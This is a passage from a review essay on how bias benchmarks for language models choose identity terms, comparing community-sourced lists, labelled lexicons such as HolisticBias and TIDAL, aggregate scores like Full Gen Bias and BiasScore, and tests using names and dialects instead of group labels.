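Participants in WinoQueer and DisaBench mainly decided which harms to test. *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) deals more directly with the choice of identity terms. It extends HONEST, a test that counts how often a model completes a sentence with a hurtful word. The researchers started from an earlier research list and added terms from their own experience, informal contact with queer people, academic literature and websites such as the Gender Census, an online survey of people outside the gender binary. The resulting list has 41 queer terms, including "enby" (a short form of "non-binary"), "demigender", "aromantic" and pronouns such as "xe", and six terms for other people, such as "straight".

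The researchers placed each term in sentences such as "X is a great ___" and had five BERT-family models fill the gap. On average, 7% of the models' first choices were words in a dictionary of hurtful language. The toxicity classifier Perspective labelled 13% of the completed sentences as attacks on someone's identity. The dictionary most often gave its worst score to "homosexual", and the classifier to "demisexual".

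Both tools had trouble with the identity terms. The dictionary lists "homosexual" as a hurtful word. Perspective labelled 13 of BERT-large's sentences about "the demisexual" as attacks, but Nozza and colleagues read them and found that four were positive or neutral. Without those four, the harm rate for the term would drop from 87% to 60%. The researchers did not check how often the terms appeared in the training text, so rarity may have affected some results too.

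Contact with a community also does not guarantee that its members want every term chosen. The list includes "transsexual" and "homosexual", which many people now avoid, and the researchers do not distinguish them from the other terms. The templates also turn adjectives into nouns, as in "The transgender is ...", which many trans people find disrespectful even though they use "transgender" for themselves. Designers who want to respect a preference therefore have to consider the whole phrase.

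For AUTALIC, Rizvi and colleagues wrote a glossary of 34 words with their annotators, at least three of whom identify as neurodivergent, and let them revise it during the work. It explains terms such as "AuDHD", which means having both autism and ADHD. The search terms for the Reddit sentences covered self-descriptions, medical language and insults. Of the sentences, 144 contain a form of "aspie", which some autistic people call themselves, and 25 contain a form of a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Annotators could use the surrounding sentences to judge who was speaking and why.

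### Weak points and possible answers

Volunteers seldom represent a whole community. WinoQueer's respondents were mostly American, and older people and several ethnic minorities were underrepresented. WinoSemitism's respondents were overwhelmingly white Americans, most of them Ashkenazi. DisaBench recruited through an employee network, which leaves out disabled people without jobs. To protect anonymity, Beuk and Spanakis collected no personal details beyond identity, so nobody can check how typical their 43 respondents were.

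Relying on a few volunteers is less of a problem for collecting stereotypes than for choosing preferred terms. A single credible report shows that a stereotype exists, and the Dutch respondents recognised 85% of a list that came mainly from Americans. But a few volunteers cannot show what most members of a community want to be called. That requires larger surveys, and even these find disagreement. Still, most papers that introduce bias tests give no reason for their terms, so a small, well-described sample is an improvement.

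Participation is also demanding. To build WinoSemitism, annotators had to read long accounts of hatred towards their own community, which Felkner and colleagues compare to the work of content moderators. The researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 could extract the stereotypes instead, and made the task easier by using the number of stereotypes that a person had found in each answer. The model's wording exactly matched the human version for only 5% of the LGBTQ+ stereotypes and 18% of the Jewish ones. Exact matches are a strict measure, but the researchers also reviewed the output by hand and judged its quality unacceptable. A current model would probably do much better at extraction, but asking community members would still matter because it lets them decide what counts as harm.

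Some preferred terms are also rare in training text, including neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ey"). *Tokenization Matters* (2023) found that models process "her" and "his" as single units but split "zyr" and "faer" into two pieces because these words are infrequent, and linked this to misgendering. Rarity can also make results hard to interpret. In Morch and Braun's survey data, German BERT scored 83.0 overall but only 11.8 for "genderfluid", with a standard error of about 23 points. As with the Konkani results, the low score may only reflect how rarely the word appeared in the model's training text.

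Supporters can reply that a model misgenders a user whether the cause is hostility or ignorance, so a benchmark should record both. Researchers can separate the two causes by teaching the model the word during the test. In *MISGENDERED* (2023), models often failed to use neopronouns even when the prompt stated them, but improved moderately after seeing a few examples, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem. Terms for the majority need the same check. Morch and Braun suspect that "cisgender" and "straight" appear mostly in writing that is already sensitive to queer people, in which case they would poorly represent how text usually treats the majority.

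Finally, a test that contains only respectful wording cannot show how a model responds to other wording. Relatives, doctors, hostile strangers and some members of the group use dispreferred terms. WinoQueer is open to this criticism because it attaches hostile claims to polite names. A person who thinks LGBTQ+ people are sinful may use a harsher word for them, so the training data may pair that claim with a polite name less often than with a slur. The score could then understate the bias the model has learned.

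This objection applies to tests that use only preferred terms, but communities can help design a test without that restriction. DisaBench includes 94 adversarial prompts, some written from the viewpoint of an employer or policymaker, and AUTALIC includes slurs. Members of a group know which insults they hear, so a survey like WinoQueer's could ask for those words as well as stereotypes.

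## The case for testing many terms and labelling their status

A benchmark can include both common words and preferred ones, and label each term as preferred, dispreferred or polarizing (meaning that members of the group are divided on it). Researchers can then compare a model's responses to "disabled" and "handicapped", or leave out the dispreferred terms when a study does not need them.

The main example is HolisticBias, a dataset by Smith and colleagues at Meta. It has 594 terms along 13 axes, such as ability, age, religion, nationality and socioeconomic class. They call the terms descriptors because some, such as "ponytailed", describe people without naming a social group. The descriptors combine with 30 nouns and 26 templates to make about 460,000 sentences. For example, "disabled", "parent" and "I am a ___" give "I am a disabled parent."

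### From brainstorming to labels

Smith and colleagues expanded their brainstormed list using a word embedding, in which a term's nearest neighbours often include other names for the same group, and WordNet, which lists synonyms. Over two dozen people, some with lived experience of the terms, then reviewed the expanded list.

The review was necessary because neither resource shows who accepts a word. Words that occur in similar sentences will be neighbours in an embedding whether or not members of the group like them. For example, the list includes both "wheelchair-bound" and "wheelchair-user".

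HolisticBias marks some terms, including "handicapped", as dispreferred and others as polarizing. Communities do not necessarily prefer the terms with neither mark, since the reviewers may simply have known of no objection to them.

Smith and colleagues argue for keeping words like "handicapped" because people may type them and training data contains them. Someone who asks for advice about "my handicapped brother" needs as good an answer as someone who asks about "my disabled brother". If the training text often pairs "handicapped" with pity, a benchmark without the word will not detect that association.

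The same two reasons could justify including slurs, which Smith and colleagues left out. One argument for leaving them out is that a slur expresses contempt as well as naming a group. If a model produces a more hostile continuation when the prompt contains a slur, researchers cannot tell whether it is responding to the group or to the tone of the prompt. But slurs are hard to separate from other terms. HolisticBias includes "trailer trash", and a later version includes "fruitcake", which is both an insult for gay men and the name of a cake.

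Smith and colleagues warn that their labels are not authoritative. The labels record what a few dozen people knew or believed when they made the list, and a reader in another country may disagree with some of the labels.

Published results can also omit the labels. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied a later version of the list to five families of language models. Their results tables include "Oriental", "hermaphrodite" and "transsexual", with a general note that not all the terms are preferred by members of the groups. The tables do not show which ones are not preferred, although the dataset's labels would have made this easy.

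### Shorter lists and other languages

Testing many terms is expensive when people have to translate them. For *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) cut the list to 118 descriptors and three templates, which professional linguists translated into 50 languages. They chose 44 descriptors because a machine translation system had produced the most toxic output for them, 45 because their translations were unstable, and 29 at random. The short list therefore contains mostly difficult terms, so an average over it is not comparable with one over the full list.

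They also removed several kinds of term by hand, including those that are nearly always pejorative ("trailer trash"), relatively rare ("affianced") or specific to the United States ("Cuban-American"). Where two terms overlapped, they kept one, such as "Native American" rather than "American Indian". Keeping only one saves work but removes the comparison that shows whether a model responds differently to two names for the same people. Some overlapping pairs remain, including "disabled" and "handicapped". Costa-jussà and colleagues replaced "neurodiverse" with "neurodivergent" and "non-native" with "immigrant". The second change alters the meaning, because a non-native speaker of a language need not be an immigrant.

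The linguists were told not to rely on personal experience when translating descriptors, on the grounds that it may introduce bias. They were to consult dictionaries and encyclopedias and document their choices. HolisticBias, by contrast, treats personal experience as a reason to trust a reviewer. A dictionary can help a translator find a word with the right meaning, but it may not record that members of a group have begun to reject that word. A status label from the English list also may not fit the translation, as the official French use of "handicapped" shows.

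Costa-jussà and colleagues translated whole sentences because in many languages the surrounding words change form to match the noun or adjective. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) describes a cheaper method that translates sentence patterns, nouns and descriptors separately and then combines them. A dataset built this way could store each translated descriptor once, with a status label from speakers of that language.

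### TIDAL: connotation and other meanings

A list of terms can record more than their status. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) presents TIDAL, a lexicon of 15,123 English identity terms and their variants. It covers race, nationality and ethnicity; religion; and sexual orientation, gender identity and related characteristics. For each entry, the lexicon records the group, whether the connotation is neutral or pejorative, and whether the word also has a meaning unrelated to identity. Klu and Sethi illustrate connotation with "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", which can refer to the same people but convey different attitudes.

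Their sample entries show how the records work:

| Entry | Identity recorded | Connotation | Meaning unrelated to identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| trans | Transgender | Neutral | Yes |
| trans folks | Transgender | Neutral | No |

About two thirds of the lexicon consists of phrases that combine an identity term with a noun for people. For example, "trans folks" removes the ambiguity of "trans" alone. A phrase can also have a different label from the word it contains, which matters for terms that people accept as adjectives but not as nouns.

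Klu and Sethi started from United Nations population tables, a coding system for political events, Wikipedia's list of names for nationalities, and glossaries from two LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign. Linguists and software added grammatical variants, misspellings and combinations. Paid contributors then researched each term in dictionaries and encyclopedias and cited their sources. If the sources lacked a usage, contributors could add it from their own knowledge.

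The TIDAL lexicon labels 216 entries as pejorative, 124 of which are also labelled neutral because their connotation depends on how people use them. A pejorative term, which people can use to demean a group, differs from a dispreferred term, which members may reject even when the speaker means well, as often happens with "handicapped". TIDAL has no category for disability and no label for terms that divide a group. Klu and Sethi acknowledge that crowdsourcing alone does not bring in many perspectives, and they call for groups to have a say in how datasets represent them.

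The record of other meanings helps to find identity terms in text. Klu and Sethi tested term matching on a large collection of online comments that people had labelled. Matching dictionary forms produced 4,079 false matches for race, nationality and ethnicity. When they also used a list of nouns for people to require that the word describe a person, false matches fell to 2,764, but missed genuine mentions rose from 32 to 586. A count of how often "black" refers to people will therefore be too high without such a filter and may be too low with one.

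Labels may also influence the people who see them. Klu and Sethi asked at least ten annotators to judge whether each of 298 comments was toxic, and showed some annotators the group and connotation of the identity terms. Agreement was 14% higher with this information than without it. But Klu and Sethi warn that the connotation labels may have biased the judgements, because annotators who follow the same label may agree more. Benchmark designers can avoid this risk by storing status labels for the analysis and hiding them from anyone who scores the model's output.

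### Full Gen Bias: variation across terms

With hundreds of terms in a test, researchers usually combine the results into one figure. Smith and colleagues call theirs Full Gen Bias. It builds on their classifier of conversational styles, and the calculation has four steps:

1. For each template and identity term, average the probability that the classifier gives to each style across all the replies.
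2. For each template and style, compute the variance of these averages across identity terms.
3. Add up the variances for all the styles.
4. Average the totals over the templates.

In symbols:

FGB = (1/T) × Σ_t Σ_s Var_d [ p(s | t, d) ]

Here T is the number of templates, and p(s | t, d) is the average probability of style s in replies to template t with identity term d. The score is zero if the mix of styles is the same for every term. It rises if the replies express sympathy for some groups and curiosity about others, even if no reply is hostile.

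Each term has the same weight, so a group with many names has more influence than a group with one. Suppose an invented test has one template, one style (sympathy) and four groups with one term each. The average probability of sympathy is 0.5 for "deaf" and 0.1 for the other three terms, which gives a variance of 0.030. Adding a second term for deaf people, to which the model responds identically, raises the variance to 0.0384, an increase of 28%, although the model has not changed. If the added term is instead a synonym for one of the other three terms, and the model responds identically to both, the variance falls to 0.0256.

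Real lists can easily include many more terms for some groups than for others. The 118 descriptors that Costa-jussà and colleagues selected include seven for people above average weight, from "plump" to "morbidly obese", but only two for nationalities, "Dominican" and "Salvadoran". An unusual response to larger people would therefore affect a model's equal-weight score far more than an unusual response to Salvadorans.

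A standard result in statistics offers a remedy, because the variance across terms is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

Both parts weight each group by its share of the terms. The within-group part measures how much the model's response depends on which name a person uses for a group, and the between-group part measures how much the average response differs from one group to another. Reporting them separately would remove the ambiguity in *Social Bias Probing*, whose score combines them. Researchers could also weight every group equally, so that adding a synonym for one group would not increase that group's influence. They would first have to decide which terms name the same group, and people disagree about pairs such as "nonbinary" and "genderfluid".

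### BiasScore: how many groups exceed the background rate

Full Gen Bias treats any difference as bias, even one between two pleasant styles. BiasScore, which Esiobu and colleagues proposed, counts only negative outputs. For one test, they inserted terms from HolisticBias into short openings such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as", which gave 214,460 prompts. A classifier then labelled whether each continuation showed negative regard.

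They then compared each subgroup's rate with the background rate, the share of negative outputs over all prompts in the test. BiasScore is the percentage of subgroups with a rate above the background:

BiasScore = 100 × (number of subgroups with a rate above the background) / (number of subgroups)

In the tests based on HolisticBias, each term is in effect its own subgroup, so synonyms again affect the score. For example, four groups might have one term each, with negative rates of 32%, 22%, 14% and 12%. With equal numbers of prompts, the background rate is 20%. Two of the four terms exceed it, so BiasScore is 50%. If a synonym for the first group is added, also with a rate of 32%, the background rises to 22.4%. The group with a rate of 22% no longer exceeds it, and BiasScore falls to 40% because only two of the five terms do. The model seems less biased, although it hasn't changed.

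The published scores also depend on the amount of data. Esiobu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the responses to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each subgroup, then compared its upper end with the background rate. A subgroup therefore counts towards the score unless there is good evidence that its rate is below the background rate. If researchers divide the same number of prompts among more terms, the intervals widen and more terms are likely to count.

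This rule makes the score hard to interpret. Esiobu and colleagues give zero as the ideal, but a model with exactly the same negative rate for every subgroup would have a BiasScore of around 97.5%, because the upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true rate only about 2.5% of the time. The score falls when many subgroups are clearly below the average, which can happen when a few subgroups with extreme rates raise that average. On the HolisticBias prompts, scores ranged from 57.4% for a small version of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 to 84.5% for Meta's language model OPT-175B. The lower score does not show that the BlenderBot model treated groups more equally.

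Long lists of terms also dominate combined scores. BLOOM 7.1B, an open model from 2022, had BiasScores of 33%, 52% and 75% on three of the five datasets. Its overall score was 64.2%, almost the same as its 64.6% on the HolisticBias prompts, because HolisticBias supplies most of the subgroups in the weighted average.

Esiobu and colleagues also advise tracking the highest rate for any subgroup, which shows severe treatment that a count would hide. But in a list of several hundred terms, the highest rate may belong to a term with little data. For the largest GPT-2 model, the term with the highest rate was "an addict", with an interval from 50% to 100%. Since "an addict" is already a noun, it probably appears in far fewer prompts than an adjective that combines with 30 nouns.

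Esiobu and colleagues suggest that future work on how often the terms occur in training data could cluster the descriptors into specific demographic groups, perhaps with help from linguists and sociologists. The same clusters would help with bias scores, if the results for individual terms stayed available.

### One group, two terms, four figures

Even with clustering, researchers must decide how to combine the terms within a group. As an invented example, suppose that a test has a background rate of 20% and that people use two terms for one group. The common term accounts for 90% of usage and has a negative rate of 30%. The preferred term accounts for the other 10% and has a negative rate of 10%. All four summaries below are reasonable.

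| Summary | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | (30% + 10%) / 2 | 20% | How does the model respond to the listed terms on average? |
| Usage-weighted mean | 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% | 28% | How often is the output negative when people mention the group? |
| Worst case | Higher of 30% and 10% | 30% | How badly can the choice of term turn out? |
| Preferred term alone | 10% | 10% | How does the model respond to the word members want used? |

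The equal-weight mean matches the background exactly, so a team using it would find no bias. The usage-weighted mean is eight points above the background, and the preferred term is ten points below it. Two teams could therefore publish opposite conclusions from the same model outputs.

The usage-weighted mean is the most relevant figure for a company that wants to know how many negative outputs its users will receive. A rough estimate of usage may be enough to calculate it. In this example, the weighted mean is above 20% whenever the common term accounts for more than half of usage, so whether its share is 70% or 90% makes little difference to the conclusion.

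It matters more whose usage the weights describe. If members of the group choose the preferred term 80% of the time, the rate across their own prompts is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. The model's outputs are then better than average when members describe themselves, but worse than the background for most text that mentions the group.

Usage weights can also hide harm to the people a test is meant to protect. If the two rates were swapped, the common term would have a negative rate of 10% and the preferred term 30%. The usage-weighted mean would be 12%, well below the background, but anyone who uses the preferred term would get a negative output three times in ten. The equal-weight mean would still be 20%, so it cannot distinguish this model from the first one.

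### Reporting each term

The main reason to report results by term is that readers can use the rate for each term to calculate all four figures and choose different weights. They can't recover those rates from a single average. Status labels also let readers check whether the high rates belong mostly to preferred or dispreferred words.

One objection is that a table of 594 terms will contain many differences that are due to chance. If a model treated all the terms alike and researchers tested each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 30 would still appear to differ from the rest. The classifier adds error too. For BlenderBot 3, its negative regard scores had a correlation of only about 0.45 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers should therefore publish the number of responses and a confidence interval for each term, correct for the number of comparisons, and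 ask people to check a sample of outputs before concluding that a model responds worse to one synonym than another.

A long table is also less convenient than a single score for a developer choosing between two models. But a benchmark can provide both by publishing the results for each term alongside a summary score and stating the weights used to calculate it. If members of a group later reject one of the words, researchers can change its label and recalculate the summary score without running the model again.

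## The case for testing without naming the group

HolisticBias, like the other benchmarks described so far, names or describes a kind of person in its prompts. Some researchers consider this a poor way to find bias, whether the identity term is common or preferred by the community. Developers may have trained a model to respond carefully to words such as "Black" or "gay", so a test that uses those words may mostly measure the effect of that training and miss how the model treats people whose group it infers from other signs.

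Much of the evidence for trained caution concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it (cited in Haq and Saldías, 2026, *Dialect vs Demographics*).

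Haq and Saldías add that users rarely announce "I am a Black male" before asking a question. This is plausible, but they give no figures, and some groups probably mention their identity more often than others. A wheelchair user who asks about hotels has to mention the wheelchair. Others may learn to state their identity because the default answer doesn't suit them. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people's use of generative AI, a participant named Tonya asked about diabetes without saying that she was Black and disabled, and found that the answers didn't relate to her.

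### Names, dialects and real conversations

First names are the oldest alternative to naming the group. Economists have long sent employers matched job applications under different names to detect discrimination, and researchers now use the same approach with language models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 called people with Arab and Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. But 18 of them rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, and the average gap was 6 points.

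Törnberg then wrote 15 pairs of introductions with the same content in AAVE and in Standard American English. All 19 models rated the AAVE writers as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and even overcorrected, the kind of hiring bias that is easiest to audit. Someone who audited only names and hiring would conclude that these models favour Black applicants. However, "ain't" may also seem informal in a job introduction, and the test had no casual Standard English version to separate the effect of informality from that of dialect.

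Researchers can use real conversations instead of writing identity signals themselves. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 chatbot conversations from 1,396 people who had given their ethnicity, gender and age. They placed each conversation before a new question about health, law, pay, government benefits or politics whose right answer did not depend on who asked. Llama 3 and Qwen3 both answered differently for Black users than for White users, and for women than for men, on more than half of the questions in some of these areas.

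That share probably overstates how often ordinary answers would change, because for health and law the researchers kept the questions on which each model was least certain. People from different groups may also talk to chatbots about different things, so the model could be responding to the topic of the earlier conversation.

### Stories from prompts that leave identity open

Open-ended tests let the model choose the characters. For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories in 2023 from five models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. Their prompts covered school, work and personal relationships, and specified no race, gender or sexuality. Half of the prompts had a single role or two equal roles, and the other half had a dominant and a subordinate role, such as a star student who mentors a struggling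 one.

The researchers worked out gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. For race they used mainly Florida voter records, in which people state their own. A name counts fractionally: "Maria" is 72.3% Latine, the researchers' gender-neutral word for Hispanic or Latino. They then calculated a subordination ratio for each group:

R_sub = p(group | subordinate role) / p(group | dominant role)

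A ratio of 1 means the group is equally common in both roles. In the school stories, the name "Maria" was given to the struggling student 13,580 times and to the star 364 times, a ratio of about 37. For "Sarah", the counts were 5,939 and 10,925, a ratio of 0.54.

The prompts contained one identity term, "American", and in the published examples with unequal roles it described only the dominant character. A model asked for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student" may make the other student foreign for contrast. In one story Maria has just moved from Mexico, and in another a struggling student called Ahmed comes from Cairo. The wording may therefore have caused some of the subordination. It can't explain the results for prompts with no subordinate role, where White characters were still 1.25 to 1.34 times as common as in the US population and non-binary characters about a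 tenth as common.

Newer models still produce stereotyped stories. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as "a non-binary person" or "a person with a low income", and the model invented the rest. Three other models then extracted the character's traits from the story. The study kept 1,580 pairs of traits that occurred together at least twice as often as they would by chance.

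A panel of 247 people in the UK rated 784 of these, and the researchers classed 118 as harmful. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and ten made high-income characters Jewish unusually often. But each prompt names a trait, so the design still depends on identity terms. "A poor person" might have produced different stories from "a person with a low income".

### Does naming the group raise or lower the score?

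If trained caution were the whole explanation, naming a group would always make a model look less biased. Haq and Saldías tested this by having Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a description of the user ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"). Others left out the description and gave the instruction in AAVE, Singapore English or Standard English.

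Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users described as Black than for those described as White. Qwen never refused, so this result comes from one model. Nearly all the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 of 1,743 were outright refusals.

Haq and Saldías's counts suggest that Gemma evaded fewer prompts in AAVE mostly because those prompts left out the identity description. It evaded 630 prompts with the Black description, 116 in AAVE, and 95 in Standard English with no description. Haq and Saldías instead conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Negative regard was 0.6 points higher for AAVE and 1.6 points higher for Singapore English than for Standard English. Stating a Black or Singaporean identity, however, had lowered it by less than a point compared with stating a White one.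 Naming the group thus increased unequal refusal but reduced bias in regard.

Naming a language variety has mostly increased measured bias. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, asked ten models to compare two writers. One version of the prompt named a writer's dialect, for instance "Alemannic German dialect", and the other showed a passage in that dialect. The models matched adjectives to the writers or made decisions about them, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. Where the two versions differed significantly, naming the dialect produced the stronger bias in 70% of comparisons for adjectives and 88% for decisions.

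The dialect passages also produced strong bias, and their resemblance to German with errors doesn't fully explain it. When Bui and colleagues added random errors to standard German, the models showed less bias against that text than against dialect on five of six traits.

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, found an effect in the same direction. Straattaal ("street language") is a Dutch urban youth variety with many words from Surinamese, Moroccan and Antillean languages, such as "doekoe" for money. Seven models assigned 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two first names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every choice fits the stereotype. The score rose by 0.36 on average when the models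 were told which words were Straattaal and which ethnic background each name had.

The same labels made no difference to 40 Dutch speakers (b = 0.00), but their average was already 0.84, which left little room for an increase. The version without labels still signalled ethnicity through names, so the comparison measures the effect of adding labels to names, not of replacing one with the other. A high score also does not necessarily mean hostility, since Straattaal developed among young people from migrant families.

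These results are compatible with trained caution if developers have concentrated on race and gender. Bui and colleagues note that safety work often addresses racism and sexism but overlooks dialect. With a label, the model also doesn't have to recognise the group, which can make a large difference. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave models four kinds of signal that a user was Black and asked them to state the user's race.

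| Signal that the user is Black | Llama 3.1 8B answers "Black" | GPT-5.2 answers "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

In their main experiment, with 14.8 million prompts, they used the same signals in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They also tested a third model, OLMo 2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured, and the difference was too large to be chance. A researcher using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of racial bias in 32% of cases.

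The kind of signal also affected the answers more than the race it conveyed did. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each signal changed the answer to every prompt. The changes correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of signal, but at only 0.66 between different kinds of signal for the same race.

OLMo 2 never identified an AAVE writer as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It apparently reacted to the form of the language without inferring race. These gaps still harm people who write in AAVE, but they provide little evidence about how the model treats Black people who write in Standard English.

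### What researchers still choose

Researchers also choose the names and write the dialect. Törnberg selected names by their closeness in an embedding to phrases such as "Arab person" and "Black American community", so identity terms shaped the test even though they never appeared in the models' input. Names can also suggest a person's class, and some occur more often than others in training text. But the exact list may matter less than these problems suggest. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists of names with little overlap, and the results had a correlation of about 0.99.

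Someone has to judge whether the dialect in a benchmark is genuine. Haq and Saldías drafted their dialect text with a language model and checked it against published descriptions, while Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker review theirs. Naming a dialect can also be as contentious as naming a group. For example, a linguist introduced the term "Straattaal" in 1999, speakers did not originally use it for themselves, and critics object to its negative connotations.

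Many groups have no distinctive names or dialect that a test could use in place of an identity term. No first name shows that someone uses a wheelchair or has epilepsy, and few distinguish a Methodist from an atheist. Shieh and colleagues could not identify transgender or bisexual characters from pronouns, and they left religion, class and disability to later research. *StereoTales* covers disability, but uses a single value, "some disability", for deafness, depression and all other disabilities.

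Open-ended tests also have difficulty with groups that models seldom write about. Shieh and colleagues found almost no names with even a 10% likelihood of being Native American, so they searched the stories for terms such as "Native American", "Inuit" and "transgender". Of 13 stories with an Inuit character, 12 were about a sick patient. They report no instances of "transwoman" or "transman", but a search for these spellings would miss "trans woman", the more common form. When a group is missing from the results, readers cannot tell whether the model left it out or the analysis failed to recognise it. A published list such as HolisticBias's at least lets readers check whether the benchmark includes the group.

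Moving identity terms from the prompt to the analysis solves part of the problem. Shieh and colleagues write "Latine" where the Florida voter records have "Hispanic", but this cannot have affected the stories because neither word was in the prompts. In a template that names the group, the same substitution might change the score.

Researchers still have to decide how to define the categories. The Florida records have no Middle Eastern category, so Shieh and colleagues had to estimate one from the names of people on Wikipedia. Had they counted these people as White, as US statistics long did, the stories about Ahmed would have counted towards the White results. Researchers who use keyword searches also still have to choose words, and their choice determines which stories they find. A test without labels also leaves out users who name their group.

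## Does the choice of wording change the measured bias?

In several studies, changing the word for a group changed the measured bias, most clearly in tools that rate the toxicity or sentiment of text. But two names for a group often differ in meaning, grammar and tone as well as in who prefers them, and few studies have varied only one of these at a time.

### Recommended and non-recommended phrases

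Hutchinson and colleagues make the most direct comparison of preferred and dispreferred wording. Their 56 disability phrases include some they marked as recommended ("a blind person", "a person with depression" and "a person with dyslexia") and some they marked as not recommended ("a sight-deficient person", "an insane person" and "a slow learner").

In a test with 1,000 Reddit sentences, the recommended phrases raised Perspective's toxicity score by 0.007 on average, and the non-recommended phrases raised it by 0.057. The second increase is about eight times the first, but both are small, probably because the other words in a typical Reddit sentence affect the score more than the phrase does. Short sentences can show much larger effects. "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, compared with 0.08 for "I am a person", even though "a blind person" is a recommended phrase.

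Recommended wording also did not remove the differences between groups. "I will fight for people who are blind" scored 0.29, compared with 0.42 for "people who are deaf" and 0.54 for "people with mental illnesses". The researchers used only recommended phrases when they had BERT complete sentences, and most phrases for disabled people still led to more negative words than phrases for people without disabilities.

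A model trained on online comments may learn to associate mental illness with violence and poverty, whichever phrase a writer uses for people who have it. In one dataset, annotators had labelled 21% of 4,889 comments about mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Even after Hutchinson and colleagues balanced the toxic and harmless comments, "homeless", "gun" and "drugs" were more common in comments about mental illness than in others.

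The phrases in the two lists differ in meaning and frequency as well as politeness. "A person with depression" and "an insane person" do not describe the same condition, and many slow learners do not have dyslexia. "A blind person" and "a sight-deficient person" are closer in meaning, but the second phrase is unusual. The gap of 0.05 therefore combines the effects of all three differences.

### When a higher score is correct

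Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion (quoted in Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022, *Characteristics of Harmful Text*). By this definition, "an insane person" should arguably score higher than "a person with depression", because people often use "insane" as an insult. Hutchinson and colleagues also describe some of the associations they found as desirable.

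The increase of 0.057 is therefore not evidence of bias against disabled people by itself. The increases for recommended phrases are better evidence, because politely mentioning a disability does not make a comment rude. To interpret the other increases, researchers would need to ask people how rude they find the same sentences. If people's ratings rose as much as the classifier's, the classifier's scores would correctly reflect the tone.

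However, a dispreferred term is only weak evidence of what the writer thinks. Someone may write "I'm handicapped" because that was the normal word when they were young, or because the equivalent is an official word in their first language. A filter that penalises the word will hide more of these people's comments. Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem, because whether they are acceptable depends on who uses them. Rauh and colleagues warn that labelling every training document that contains a reclaimed slur as harmful is likely to make a model worse at handling other language from the group that reclaimed it.

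What counts as bias also depends on the task. A comment filter may reasonably treat a disrespectful word as a sign of rudeness, but a medical assistant should recommend the same treatment for a patient whatever the referring doctor calls them. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested models on pairs of patient notes, one neutral and one stigmatizing, and reports that stigmatizing language skews the models' decisions. One of the stigmatizing notes calls a man with sickle cell disease "narcotic dependent" and "poorly compliant" with his medication. The stigmatizing notes also contain phrases that blame patients or cast doubt on their accounts, so the result does not isolate the effect of any single identity term.

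### Clinical terms and terms from Twitter

In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) compared clinical terms for disability with commonly used ones, which is closer to the choice that benchmark designers face. They selected five clinical terms using published guidelines and material from the CDC, the US public health agency. From 2,000 randomly selected tweets, they took five of the most common terms in discussions of disability.

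| Clinical terms | Common terms |
|---|---|
| Autism Spectrum Disorder | Autistic |
| Hearing Loss | Deaf |
| Visual Impairment | Blind |
| Depression | Physically Handicapped |
| Attention Deficit Disorder | Mentally Handicapped |

The researchers collected sentences about disability from Twitter and Reddit and replaced "disability" or "disabled" with each of these terms. For comparison, they inserted terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical", and everyday adjectives such as "new". This gave 4,201 sentences, which they scored with four sentiment tools and two versions of the toxicity classifier Toxic-BERT. A worse result means a higher toxicity score or a lower sentiment score.

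| Tool | Measures | Clinical terms | Common terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-BERT, original version | Toxicity | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" version | Toxicity | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| TextBlob | Sentiment | 0.05 | −0.18 |
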